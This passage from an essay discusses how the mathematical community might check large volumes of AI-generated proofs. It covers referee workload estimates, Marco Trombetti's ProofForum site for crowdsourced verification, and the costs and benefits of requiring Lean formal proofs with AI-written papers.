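The average result in OpenAI's release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A referee's report usually takes eight to ten hours, so reading each of the roughly 397 papers without Lean code once would take about 3,200 to 4,000 hours. At First Proof's pace in June, about 300 referees would need two days to cover them. Both estimates are probably too low, because some of OpenAI's papers are very long and experts in the relevant fields also have other papers to write and referee.

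Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, has tried to recruit more people to check proofs by giving them credit. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public website where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, suggest corrections, point out that a result is already known, or certify that a proof seems correct. This makes checking a visible contribution, like writing. Trombetti argues that prompting the model, verifying the proof and making it understandable should not automatically earn the same kind of credit. A shared record of attempts could also save researchers from paying to generate the same proof, or the same failed attempt, several times.

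As an experiment, Trombetti posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, on ProofForum without checking every detail. This is honest, since the site's stated purpose is to have proofs checked, but it leaves the hard work of checking to strangers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that mathematicians ignore most published theorems, and they are unlikely to pay more attention to unchecked ones. ProofForum is more likely to help with problems that somebody already cares about.

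Requiring a formal proof with every AI-written paper seems simpler. Authors would do most of the checking instead of readers, and Lean would catch a sign error like the one in October in any part it checked. OpenAI has said that it will add more formal proofs as it obtains them, which is close to this requirement.

Such a rule would still leave work for people. Authors could supply code for only an intermediate result, as OpenAI did with about 38 theorems, so a journal would have to require code for the main theorem and find someone to read its statement. Reading the statement is easy when Mathlib has the definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, but in other areas it can mean reading thousands of lines. Lean also can't check whether a result is new, so it would not have revealed that GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions were unoriginal.

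The rule could be unfair to authors with little money or computing power, who may have used a model for one lemma and can explain the rest themselves. It could also encourage authors to neglect the informal text. Trombetti worries that students would have to learn from enormous formal proofs that certify theorems without showing why they are true. Trombetti also considers turning such proofs into readable arguments a real mathematical contribution.

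These objections are weaker for a company that publishes hundreds of results at once. It has models that can formalize many of its proofs, and volunteers can't referee them as fast as it produces them. It could also hold back a paper until someone has formalized or refereed every unpublished result the paper depends on. In October, that would have held back the two papers that depended on the faulty construction.
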